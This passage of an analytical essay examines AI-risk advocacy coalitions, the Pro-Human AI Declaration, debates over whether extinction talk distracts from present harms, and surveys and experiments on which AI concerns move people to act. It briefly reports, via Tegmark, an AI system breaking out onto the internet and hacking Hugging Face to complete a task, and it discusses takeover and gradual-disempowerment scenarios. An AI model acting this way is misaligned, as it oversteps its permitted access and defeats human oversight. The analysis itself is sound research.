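A sceptic could say that the declaration is the institute's own campaign with other people's names on it. The institute invited the guests, wrote the preamble and ran the poll it used to promote the text. The principle on superintelligence repeats the demand in the institute's October 2025 statement almost word for word. The January and March versions are nearly identical, so any serious bargaining must have happened before the January version. Hardin says the coalition wrote the principles during several workshops, but nobody has published the earlier drafts that would show who changed what.

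The partners seem to have done more than lend their names. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but told Nguyen that she had helped with the drafting. Her union already had its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, and she found them remarkably close to the institute's views. "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it," she said. The two sets of views fit almost exactly what Snow and his co-authors meant by frames that are congruent but unconnected.

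The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body linked to the main American trade union federation, distanced itself more openly. It published a supplement to the declaration that supported "the spirit" of the principles and added what it thought was missing. It argued that work is an essential part of human dignity and must be central to any debate about AI. Its eight policies begin with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining, and none of them concerns superintelligence. The institute also stressed the technology's limitations and denied that AI supersedes the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. The Future of Life Institute fears superintelligence and expects far more of the technology, yet both organisations endorsed the same principles. The federation itself did not sign, and Nguyen had to correct her article after the Future of Life Institute wrongly listed the federation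 as a signatory.

Other partners also describe the project in their own terms. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* focuses on harm to young people in its account of the New Orleans meeting. Ekō, the online campaigning group that had already run the superintelligence petition for its members, invites the public to sign the declaration by attacking billionaires who, it says, treat the world as a laboratory, and by complaining of surveillance, propaganda, and higher energy and healthcare bills. Another version of the appeal, Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration*, seeks a million supporters, whose names the organisers will deliver to policymakers and company executives. People who sign it endorse the five themes by name, but the appeal does not mention superintelligence. A million signatures would therefore be much weaker evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence than of anger at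 technology companies.

The institute has widened its own frame, which is extension, as its advertisements and its work in Florida had already shown. If the teachers' union withdrew, the principles on children would probably survive, because the institute now campaigns on children itself. Its relationship with the unions, churches and parents' groups is bridging, because they had their concerns before Tegmark called and still campaign on them. Some partners may have moved beyond bridging. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, complained to Nguyen about the psychological effects of life online, economic inequality and the companies' indifference to "an existential threat to humanity" all together.

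The preamble fits neither label neatly. The institute uses it to attribute harms to children, workers and democratic government to a "race to replace" people, which offers a shared diagnosis as well as a shared list. But the January version of the preamble carries only the institute's name, and signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles, so a church could sign without accepting the institute's explanation of the harms.

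### What a coalition adds

The institute's demands were already popular without partners. In its own poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted protection for children from manipulative AI. Weingarten saw the alliance as a way to put pressure on lawmakers. She told Nguyen that her union could push for child safety alone, but that lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, religious organisations and people from the opposing party joined in. Politicians who can ignore AI researchers may find it harder to ignore teachers and pastors at the same time. The institute is a charity that cannot endorse candidates, and at the launch neither it nor its allies had a clear plan for turning agreement into votes.

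The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the most permanent organisation to grow out of this network. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data online. Its executive director, Lara Galinsky, represented Project Liberty at the New Orleans meeting. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, help countries other than the United States and China act together, and develop messages that "move people from concern to action". It also plans to encourage demand for better AI products and design a "pro-human AI stack", meaning systems that are safe, open and fair.

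Its leadership is narrower than the declaration's list of signatories. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the Canadian research institute Mila and the firm Ergo Impact. It includes no union, church or parents' group. The plan to build better AI could also cause friction. PauseAI and ControlAI want companies to stop developing the most powerful systems, and some catastrophic-risk advocates oppose releasing such systems openly because nobody can recall them. A promise of systems that are both safe and open will appeal more to people who mainly object to a handful of corporations controlling the technology.

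### The objection that extinction talk distracts

Some present-harm advocates would refuse to join such a coalition whatever its demands, because they believe that talk of extinction does damage in itself. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose *Stochastic Parrots* paper the pause letter had cited, published a reply on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype about powerful digital minds had overshadowed these and drawn attention away from harms already happening. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that people and companies cause these harms and that regulators should hold them to account.

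The critics' reply is awkward for Stix and Maas. The two sides agreed on a policy but not on the reasons for it, which is what an incompletely theorised agreement is meant to resolve. But the critics objected to the reasons themselves, because they thought signing a text about runaway machines would help spread a false belief about what the machines are.

Other critics developed the argument, which in its strongest form makes two claims. The first is that officials, journalists and donors have limited time, so attention to a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for problems such as a biased welfare system. The second is that companies benefit from this focus, because a product that might end the world seems powerful enough to be worth investing in, and a law about future systems places little burden on them today. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday encourages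 countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians can use distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones.

Present-harm researchers and catastrophic-risk advocates also have a long history of bad feeling. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes present-harm researchers who struggled for years to get funding or a hearing, and some who suffered professionally for speaking out, often at companies that later took up the language of catastrophe. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, though the company said she had resigned. Critics saw catastrophic-risk advocates as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at placing sympathisers in influential posts.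 When those advocates propose an alliance, researchers who have lost out to them may reasonably wonder whose priorities will come first.

### What the replies establish

Swoboda and colleagues formalise and test the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI causes today. The argument is that such talk distracts because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

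They find little support for any of the four:

- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success would have produced both the investment and the fear.
- **Executives.** Business leaders have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played the risks down.
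- **Company messaging.** Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because of inaccurate and biased pictures, so companies do worry about present harms, at least when these damage the brand. A firm that talked up catastrophe would also be inviting stricter rules.
- **Legislation.** Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

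They conclude that the objection is "largely unsupported", though they grant that there may be some distraction in practice. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Readers can still check their reasoning, which is stronger at some points than others. They offer plausible alternative causes for what the critics describe, but these do not prove that talk of extinction made no difference. They also observe that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while attention to existential risk was rising, but the evidence they cite dates from 2023, and a critic could answer that interest might otherwise have grown faster. One of their examples is no longer persuasive, because Donald Trump has revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which addressed bias, fraud and job displacement.

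An example in their paper exposes a weakness in the claim about who benefits. The sceptics of talk about existential risk whom they quote include Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who wanted full attention on current problems while Meta was building some of the largest models in the world. Which kind of talk helps a company depends on the law it is trying to stop. An executive who faces a proposed limit on future systems gains by saying that only today's harms matter, while one who faces a rule on biased hiring software gains by talking about the distant future.

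These arguments won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the roots of the dispute. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally expect such systems to be possible, and compare a narrow focus on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Their opponents consider the risk negligible, or the outcome impossible in the foreseeable future, so they see even a little attention to it as wasted. People who disagree about that likelihood will also disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they accept the same figures on funding and legislation. Researchers have run experiments on the narrower question of whether warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms.

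By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) accepts part of the complaint. It argues that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk shuts out researchers who approach it from other angles, misleads the public about what the field does and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of catastrophe. Its review of 383 papers found that most of the field's work concerned practical problems with existing systems, such as keeping a model accurate when its data is noisy or stopping an attacker from fooling it. Some of these problems matter on any timescale. Protection against attackers, for example, matters both to a hospital that uses diagnostic software and to people who fear that a much more powerful system could escape control.

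This is some evidence for the plausible connection that Gerhards and Rucht's hypothesis requires, though in engineering and not in politics. The connection may be weaker than it appears, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mainly peer-reviewed work published before November 2023 and left out the online forums where people worried about existential risk do much of their writing.

### When the frames are compatible

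The case of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute suggests that two groups can disagree about what AI will be able to do and still bridge their frames. If superintelligence never arrives, the unions lose nothing from a prohibition on it. Bridging is harder when one group believes that the other's message harms its cause, because each joint appearance helps to spread that message. The *Stochastic Parrots* reply expressed this belief in 2023.

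The declaration's organisers removed some grounds for the objection. They kept companies out of the meeting and cast them as the opponent, so the charge that extinction talk serves the industry is harder to make against this text than against the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which several of the industry's leaders signed. They also left extinction out of the text. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, signed alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell, although in 2023 she had argued that the real danger lay in the corporations that control AI and not in machines becoming conscious. The exclusion of industry has since weakened, as the signatories now include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft.

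Other present-harm advocates have built their own alliances. The research group Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, signed a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute. Neither appears on the New Orleans list, but four other signatories had people on it: Ekō, Economic Security California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the campaign group Demand Progress, which signed through its education fund. Colin McGlynn, who advises Demand Progress on AI policy, wrote in his biography for the New Orleans meeting that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason, and that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety hurts both.

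## The case for redefining the problem as one underlying cause

Coalition partners can agree on a demand while each keeps its own explanation of the danger. Some advocates want a shared explanation too. They argue that extinction, job loss and bias all come from one underlying cause, so anyone who wants to prevent one of them has to deal with that cause. If the argument succeeds, this is frame transformation, because people who had seen several unrelated problems, or none, come to see a single one.

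Advocates disagree about the cause. Some blame the power and incentives of AI companies. Others argue that the harms people already suffer can build up until societies break down or stop serving the people in them.

### Blaming the companies

Six days before the pause letter, an early version of the first argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about extinction from AI exchange ideas. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, Deogin (2023) argued that harm from AI is not inevitable, because developers choose to build the systems and other people choose to deploy them. If both stopped, every kind of harm would stop. Deogin added that a handful of companies make most of these choices and can affect a large part of humanity without any oversight, and concluded that this unaccountable power is the root cause, whichever harm one fears most.

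The argument is meant to hold however capable AI turns out to be. Deogin imagined two worlds. In one, AI systems are "stochastic parrots" that imitate language without understanding it, and companies use the promise of general intelligence to hide the damage their unreliable products do. In the other, superintelligence is close, and the same research endangers everyone. People in either world have reason to slow the research, reduce the hype and put the companies under public scrutiny. Deogin worked on solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and wrote that much smaller coalitions had held back that technology for at least a decade.

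Present-harm advocates would have to change little to accept this diagnosis. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were already criticizing concentrated power in 2023, and Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, similarly accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. Deogin's readers on the forum had more to change. Many of them saw extinction risk as the technical problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Deogin told them that the AI ethics researchers they had been quarrelling with were broadly right about the source of the danger.

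Max Tegmark's language has moved in the same direction. In 2023 he called competition between companies "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. His *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) described an arms race "driven by corporate profits". Later that year he used the term "suicide race", and Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024) quotes him predicting that the winner will lose control to a "future machine species". By 2026 his phrase was "race to replace".

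Tegmark gives a reason to think that replacing workers and replacing humanity are connected, so the phrase's double meaning may be more than a convenient pun. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 interview, he said that companies want robots with two arms and two legs because workplaces suit human bodies. He said the biggest profits come from replacing workers, so that their wages go to the owners of the machines. If the companies succeed, millions or billions of robots will be smarter than people, who might then lose control of them. In this account, job loss and loss of control would both follow from the pursuit of profit.

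Other campaigners make much the same argument. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Conkling's *How to prevent an AI race to recklessness*, argues that companies can justify the money they have invested only by replacing human labour. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, Anthony Aguirre blames Silicon Valley's "reckless race-to-replace humans" for harm to children as well as job losses and the concentration of power. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), its appeal against the billionaires, Ekō tells people who call themselves simply "anti-AI" that AI could enrich humanity under different control. This is an attempt at transformation, because it asks them to blame the technology's owners instead of the technology.

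### When present harms add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) offers a different way to connect smaller harms to existential catastrophe, which she defines as extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes abruptly, for example when a superintelligence pursuing a badly chosen goal seizes the resources that people need to live. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken societies over time until an event triggers a collapse that they cannot reverse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

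Kasirzadeh was responding to the habit of treating these as separate subjects. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that harms of the kind Gebru studies could become existentially serious in combination.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals can break into household devices. Each problem seems survivable on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that AI trading systems had already made unstable. People who no longer trust the news or their governments begin to riot. Countries preoccupied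 with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with stable markets and trusted institutions might have recovered from the same attack.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such trigger. It holds that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income, and with it the spending that lets them influence what the economy produces.

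People could lose political influence as they lose economic influence. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which allows them to automate further. Kulveit and his colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have a shrinking say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They think absolute disempowerment could end in human extinction.

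Under this argument, job loss is a step towards losing control, rather than a separate harm as in an extended message, because people lose the work that made employers and governments need them. An office worker who accepted the argument would see her redundancy as part of a political change as well as a personal misfortune.

This diagnosis also makes the companies less central. Kulveit and his colleagues expect competition to drive out managers who refuse to hand decisions to AI, so replacing greedy executives with conscientious ones would not help much. Ketelaars found that protesters responded more to frames that blamed a specific person or organisation, so this is a harder message to campaign on. Kulveit and his colleagues propose some ways to slow or avert the process, but they also say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. A campaigner who adopted their diagnosis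 would still have to find a convincing remedy.

The table applies each explanation to four harms. Some entries are interpretations of the arguments, since none of the writers tries to explain all four.

| Harm | Company power | Accumulating harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Owners profit by taking the money that went to wages | Mass unemployment makes societies less stable | People lose income and bargaining power |
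| Bias | Companies sell systems without adequate checks | Unfair profiling deepens inequality | Not part of the core argument |
| Misinformation | Companies profit from cheap content and attention | Distrust prevents a joint response to a crisis | Companies and states can steer opinion against resistance |
| Extinction | Companies race to build systems that nobody can control | A shock brings down weakened societies | People can no longer obtain what they need to live |

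Bias fits the single-cause account worst, because a public agency could train software on its own past decisions and discriminate without any powerful AI company being involved. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the sequence from blackout to war would be much the same without discriminatory profiling, and she accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. A campaigner who tells people harmed by biased software that it matters as a step towards extinction may also confirm their suspicion that the campaigner really cares about extinction, not bias.

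### Catastrophe without the earlier harms

A sudden loss of control need not involve bias or job loss. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small example. As Tegmark described it to Democracy Now!, OpenAI's system spent four and a half days on a task, found that the best way to complete it was to break out onto the internet, and then hacked into Hugging Face and three other organisations. Tegmark said the incident did no enormous harm, but a far more capable system could do something similar with fatal results, even in a country with full employment and fair hiring.

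Someone who blames the companies can reply that OpenAI chose to build and test the system while competing with its rivals. Incentives explain why somebody took the risk, but not why the system behaved as it did. The reply also does not show that corporate power is the only source of the danger, since a government laboratory could make the same mistake. When reporters asked Donald Trump about the hack, he answered that the United States must not come second to China. That rivalry would continue even if the state took over every AI company.

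Blaming corporate power also leaves the remedy unsettled. Deogin recommended using competition law against the companies, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes AI monopolies. But if competition drives the race, as Tegmark said in 2023, breaking up a dominant company could add competitors and make loss of control more likely. Catastrophic-risk advocates who blame corporate power therefore still need a limit that applies to every developer.

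Kasirzadeh avoids part of the objection because she does not claim that all catastrophes have one cause. She thinks both hypotheses deserve attention and recommends different measures for each: international controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch for harms building up across sectors. A campaigner who cites her to show that extinction is simply the last stage of present harms overstates her claim. Voters who believed the campaigner might also conclude that fixing present harms had removed the risk of extinction.

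### Are the gradual scenarios plausible?

Gradual scenarios have a different weakness. They require many things to go wrong over many years while nobody manages to stop them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit's group explains well enough how this could happen. He accuses both of technological determinism, the view that technology advances largely under its own momentum while society adapts to it. The feedback they describe always makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken workers, which makes the next round of automation easier. They neglect feedback in the other direction, in which job losses provoke strikes, new parties and laws that slow automation.

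English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers bargained for limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects similar conflicts between people whose living depends on AI companies and people whom AI has put out of work. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies.

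Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the companies' growing wealth would help them win over governments and the public, and that states could use AI to influence citizens and make resistance harder. They also describe a world in which employers need workers less and less, which weakens the historical comparison because a strike works when the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička himself concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

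He has a good answer, though: people can organise before they lose their leverage, and many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better placed to do so. The disagreement then comes down to how long employers and governments will need people, and neither side has evidence that settles it. Opposition has time to grow if they will need people for another twenty years, but it may come too late if they will need them for only five.

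*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the steps more explicit with a flowchart in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces people from paid work, and those people can no longer afford to survive. This makes it easier to see where a government could intervene. Much of the intervention would come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. But the flowchart follows an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it clarifies the steps without showing that they are likely. Kasirzadeh defends the complexity of her own model as realistic, but admits that researchers do not yet know how to identify the critical thresholds or calculate how the smaller risks combine.

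Jedlička's critique weakens these scenarios more as forecasts than as warnings. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A frightening prediction can then turn out wrong because it moved people to prevent what it describes, which is what a campaigner would want. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate.

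### Evidence that an audience has changed

A campaign can publish a new diagnosis that none of its readers accept, so to find out whether a transformation has happened, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they encountered the campaign. They could ask, as the Brussels study did, who or what is to blame, with separate questions about job loss, biased decisions and the danger of losing control. Transformation would mean that people who used to give unrelated answers now traced the harms to one cause. Asking again months later about a harm the campaign never mentioned, such as a wrongful arrest, would help to show whether they could use the explanation themselves or had only learned a slogan. Researchers would also need a comparison group, since events such as the Hugging Face attack change people's minds without any campaign.

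No AI campaign seems to have published evidence of this kind. The existing evidence shows that the language has spread, and copying a text shows that somebody approved of it. A Malaysian consumer group's *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It* repeats much of the declaration's preamble almost word for word, but omits the part closest to extinction, a sentence about a fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity.

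The declaration's partners have not clearly accepted its framing either. In its supplement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute does not adopt the phrase "race to replace". It asks for workers to have a say in when and how employers use AI, and warns against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. A labour organisation might have said the same before the declaration existed.

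The poll published with the declaration does not show whether people attribute the harms to one underlying cause, because respondents were not asked what causes them. They chose between two bundles of ideas, one combining human control with privacy, child protection and accountable companies, and the other favouring fast progress with few rules. The first won by 80% to 10%, with the support of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's, but someone who cared only about children could have chosen it.

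Politicians on the American left may be growing more concerned about advanced AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Both politicians are better known for other causes, but they appealed to the fears of scientists and engineers, so this looks more like amplification of trust in experts than acceptance of a single underlying cause.

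Some people who hold the corporate-power diagnosis held it before they thought much about AI. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a struggle of the public and experts against corporations and governments, and compares it to the fight over climate change. Its writer reports spending a lifetime in campaigns of that kind. For such a person the diagnosis amplifies an old belief, and researchers who ran a survey only after the campaign would mistake it for a new one.

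Ekō could avoid that mistake fairly easily. Everyone who signs its petition gives an email address, as the Belgian coalition's supporters did, so Ekō could ask new signatories what they blame for each harm before sending them anything else, and ask them again a year later.

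## Which concerns move people to act: surveys and experiments

All four approaches depend on guesses about how people will react to a message, and researchers have begun to test some of those guesses. Most of their studies measure what people worry about. A few measure which message people prefer or whether they will sign a petition, and these produce a different ranking of concerns. A campaigner relying only on the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries might print a leaflet about chatbots replacing human relationships, while one relying only on a British trial of willingness to act would choose the environment.

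### What people worry about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. About two-thirds of parents said they would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one.

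Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a social problem. The two results are compatible because respondents expected AI to make almost everything they cared about worse. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public sees AI less as a problem in itself than as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. If so, an organisation that extends its frame to unemployment or mental health takes up a concern that people already rank above AI. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to worsen almost everything", 2026) makes the same comparison for Sweden. Futurion, a think tank that worked with Seismic on the survey, found Swedes more pessimistic about AI's effects than people in the five countries had been a year earlier.

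The foundation also wanted to know who was likely to act. Its researchers asked respondents to place themselves between the statements in each of fifteen opposed pairs, then used software to sort them into twenty groups. They picked out five groups that combined concern about AI, or a feeling that it threatened their jobs, with a habit of civic action. Among these, the Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly but fear for their own jobs, and they protest much more often than the average citizen. The World Guardians feel fairly secure at work but worry about future generations, and many of them vote and sign petitions. Together the two groups represent about 51 million people. However, these people take part in politics generally, so their habits do not show that a message about AI would move them to act.

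One advocate of messages about everyday harms has cited the foundation as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings of extinction multiplied. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the foundation did its fieldwork in a single month and the earlier figure would have to come from somebody else's poll, with its own question and sample. Trippenbach and his colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite the foundation's survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%.

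Differences in wording could produce a gap of that size. In Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools questions from many polls, average agreement was 61.6% across twelve questions about superintelligence and loss of control, 49.2% across thirteen about concern over extinction or catastrophe, and 28.2% across five about perceived risk of extinction. The highest and lowest averages are 33 points apart, slightly more than the supposed fall. Until a pollster asks comparable samples the same question in different years, campaigners can't use the drop as evidence that warnings of extinction have backfired.

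AI may have moved up the list of public concerns since 2025. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of advanced and emerging economies in which AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The ranking of particular worries also varies between polls. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job loss, the most common fear in every state. The next most common fear, at 56%, was that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in how the public's fears appear, though this is not a flattering result for it.

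People who already want a pause seem to have different priorities. JUST Capital, a non-profit that polls the public about business, asked American supporters of a pause which concern they would most want addressed. Data privacy and security came first with 21%, followed by safety or loss of control with 20%, and then the accuracy of AI's answers. Job loss was not in the top three. PauseAI also wants a pause, but its jobs campaign leaves loss of control until last.

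The polls described here, including JUST Capital's, predate Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of September 2026. Pollsters do not seem to have published any survey conducted since then, so it is too early to say whether the posts changed what people worry about.

### Which message people choose, and what they sign

Polls easily find people who agree with concerns about AI. In Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, respondents chose safety over economic opportunity on all six questions that set one against the other, from copyright to companies' access to health records. But answering a poll takes little effort, and Klandermans's distinction between winning agreement and getting people to take part applies to almost every poll on the subject.

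Trippenbach and his colleagues tried to measure something closer to action. In October 2025 they tested eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children, whose scores varied least with wording. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

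The researchers present the test as showing what would move people to act, but respondents only chose between sentences. The ranking is also relative, so the theme that came last may still persuade many people. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist, written in the voice of a patient who no longer knew what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

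Messages about AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which are present harms. Messages about present harms therefore did not always do better than messages about catastrophic risks. Many people have seen footage of a nuclear explosion or lived through a pandemic, which may make such catastrophes easier to imagine than an AI takeover.

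Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign would have to persuade such people that redundancy is a public wrong rather than a private difficulty, which is frame transformation. A leaflet that only mentioned redundancies might win their agreement without moving them to act.

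The most direct evidence on willingness to act comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In its proposal on the funding website Manifund, it wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The researchers planned to divide participants into eight conditions, present different harms, and measure both intended and actual actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. They preregistered the British trial, recording their plans in advance, and randomly assigned its 3,467 adult participants. The results came out in March 2026.

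Participants read about a harm, and the researchers then scored their willingness to act. According to accounts of the results, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the scores relative to the highest one. If so, the order of the harms is a safer guide than the distances between them, because a fairly small difference in answers could look very large depending on where the scale begins. The score of 14 would not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, or necessarily that people who read about extinction were a seventh as willing to act as those who read about environmental harm.

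By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention because signing was an action outside the study. But the figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it cannot be used to tell whether the environmental text produced more signatures than the extinction text. If the researchers kept to eight conditions, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, a comparison between two conditions could reliably detect only differences of at least eight or nine percentage points.

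The news probably affected the answers too. The researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written comments during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. A trial run a few months earlier or later might have produced a different order.

Ketelaars found that protesters responded most to frames about everyday life and a specific culprit, which may explain why the environment came first. Campaigners can link AI's use of water and electricity to a particular data centre and its developer, and residents can ask their council to refuse planning permission. Job losses are spread across thousands of employers, and superintelligence does not yet exist. This explanation is only a guess, because the British participants were reading at home, not protesting.

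The table puts the three studies side by side.

| Concern | Share worried (five countries, June 2025) | Rank among six message themes (United States, October 2025) | Willingness to act (Britain, March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not reported | Not tested | 100 |
| Job loss | 57% | First | 58 |
| Harm to relationships or children | 60% | Second | 38 |
| Loss of control or extinction | About 60% | Last | 14 |

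The items in each row match only roughly. In the last row, the survey figure is for concern about losing control, while the other two columns are about extinction, a more extreme outcome. Even so, people were about equally worried about the last three concerns but much more willing to act on some than on others, so a campaigner could not have predicted the right-hand column from the percentages on the left.

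Politicising AI may also make worried people less likely to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which recorded both their opinions and their signatures on real online petitions. Participants knew little about AI and automation, and pessimism was widespread, but the researchers concluded that politicising the subject reduced its potential to mobilise people. This gives campaigners on job loss a reason to be careful about tying the issue to a party. The study concerned AI's economic effects, so it does not show how people would react if politicians argued about extinction.

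### Whether one warning weakens another

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained by far the greater worry. They were testing a claim that critics of extinction warnings often make, that these warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, then measured how concerned participants were about different dangers.

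This is good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or job loss. It does less to answer the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, who worried about where regulators and the press direct their attention. Survey respondents can be very concerned about several harms at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which ones to discuss.

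Given this finding, adding extinction to a leaflet about jobs probably won't make readers less worried about their jobs. It may still make them less willing to sign, for example because the mention of extinction makes the whole leaflet seem far-fetched. Hoes and Gilardi studied concern, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

### A linked message in front of focus groups

No published study seems to have compared a linked message with its separate parts. The closest is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which summarizes focus groups that the American research firm held on four dates in July and August 2026. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment.

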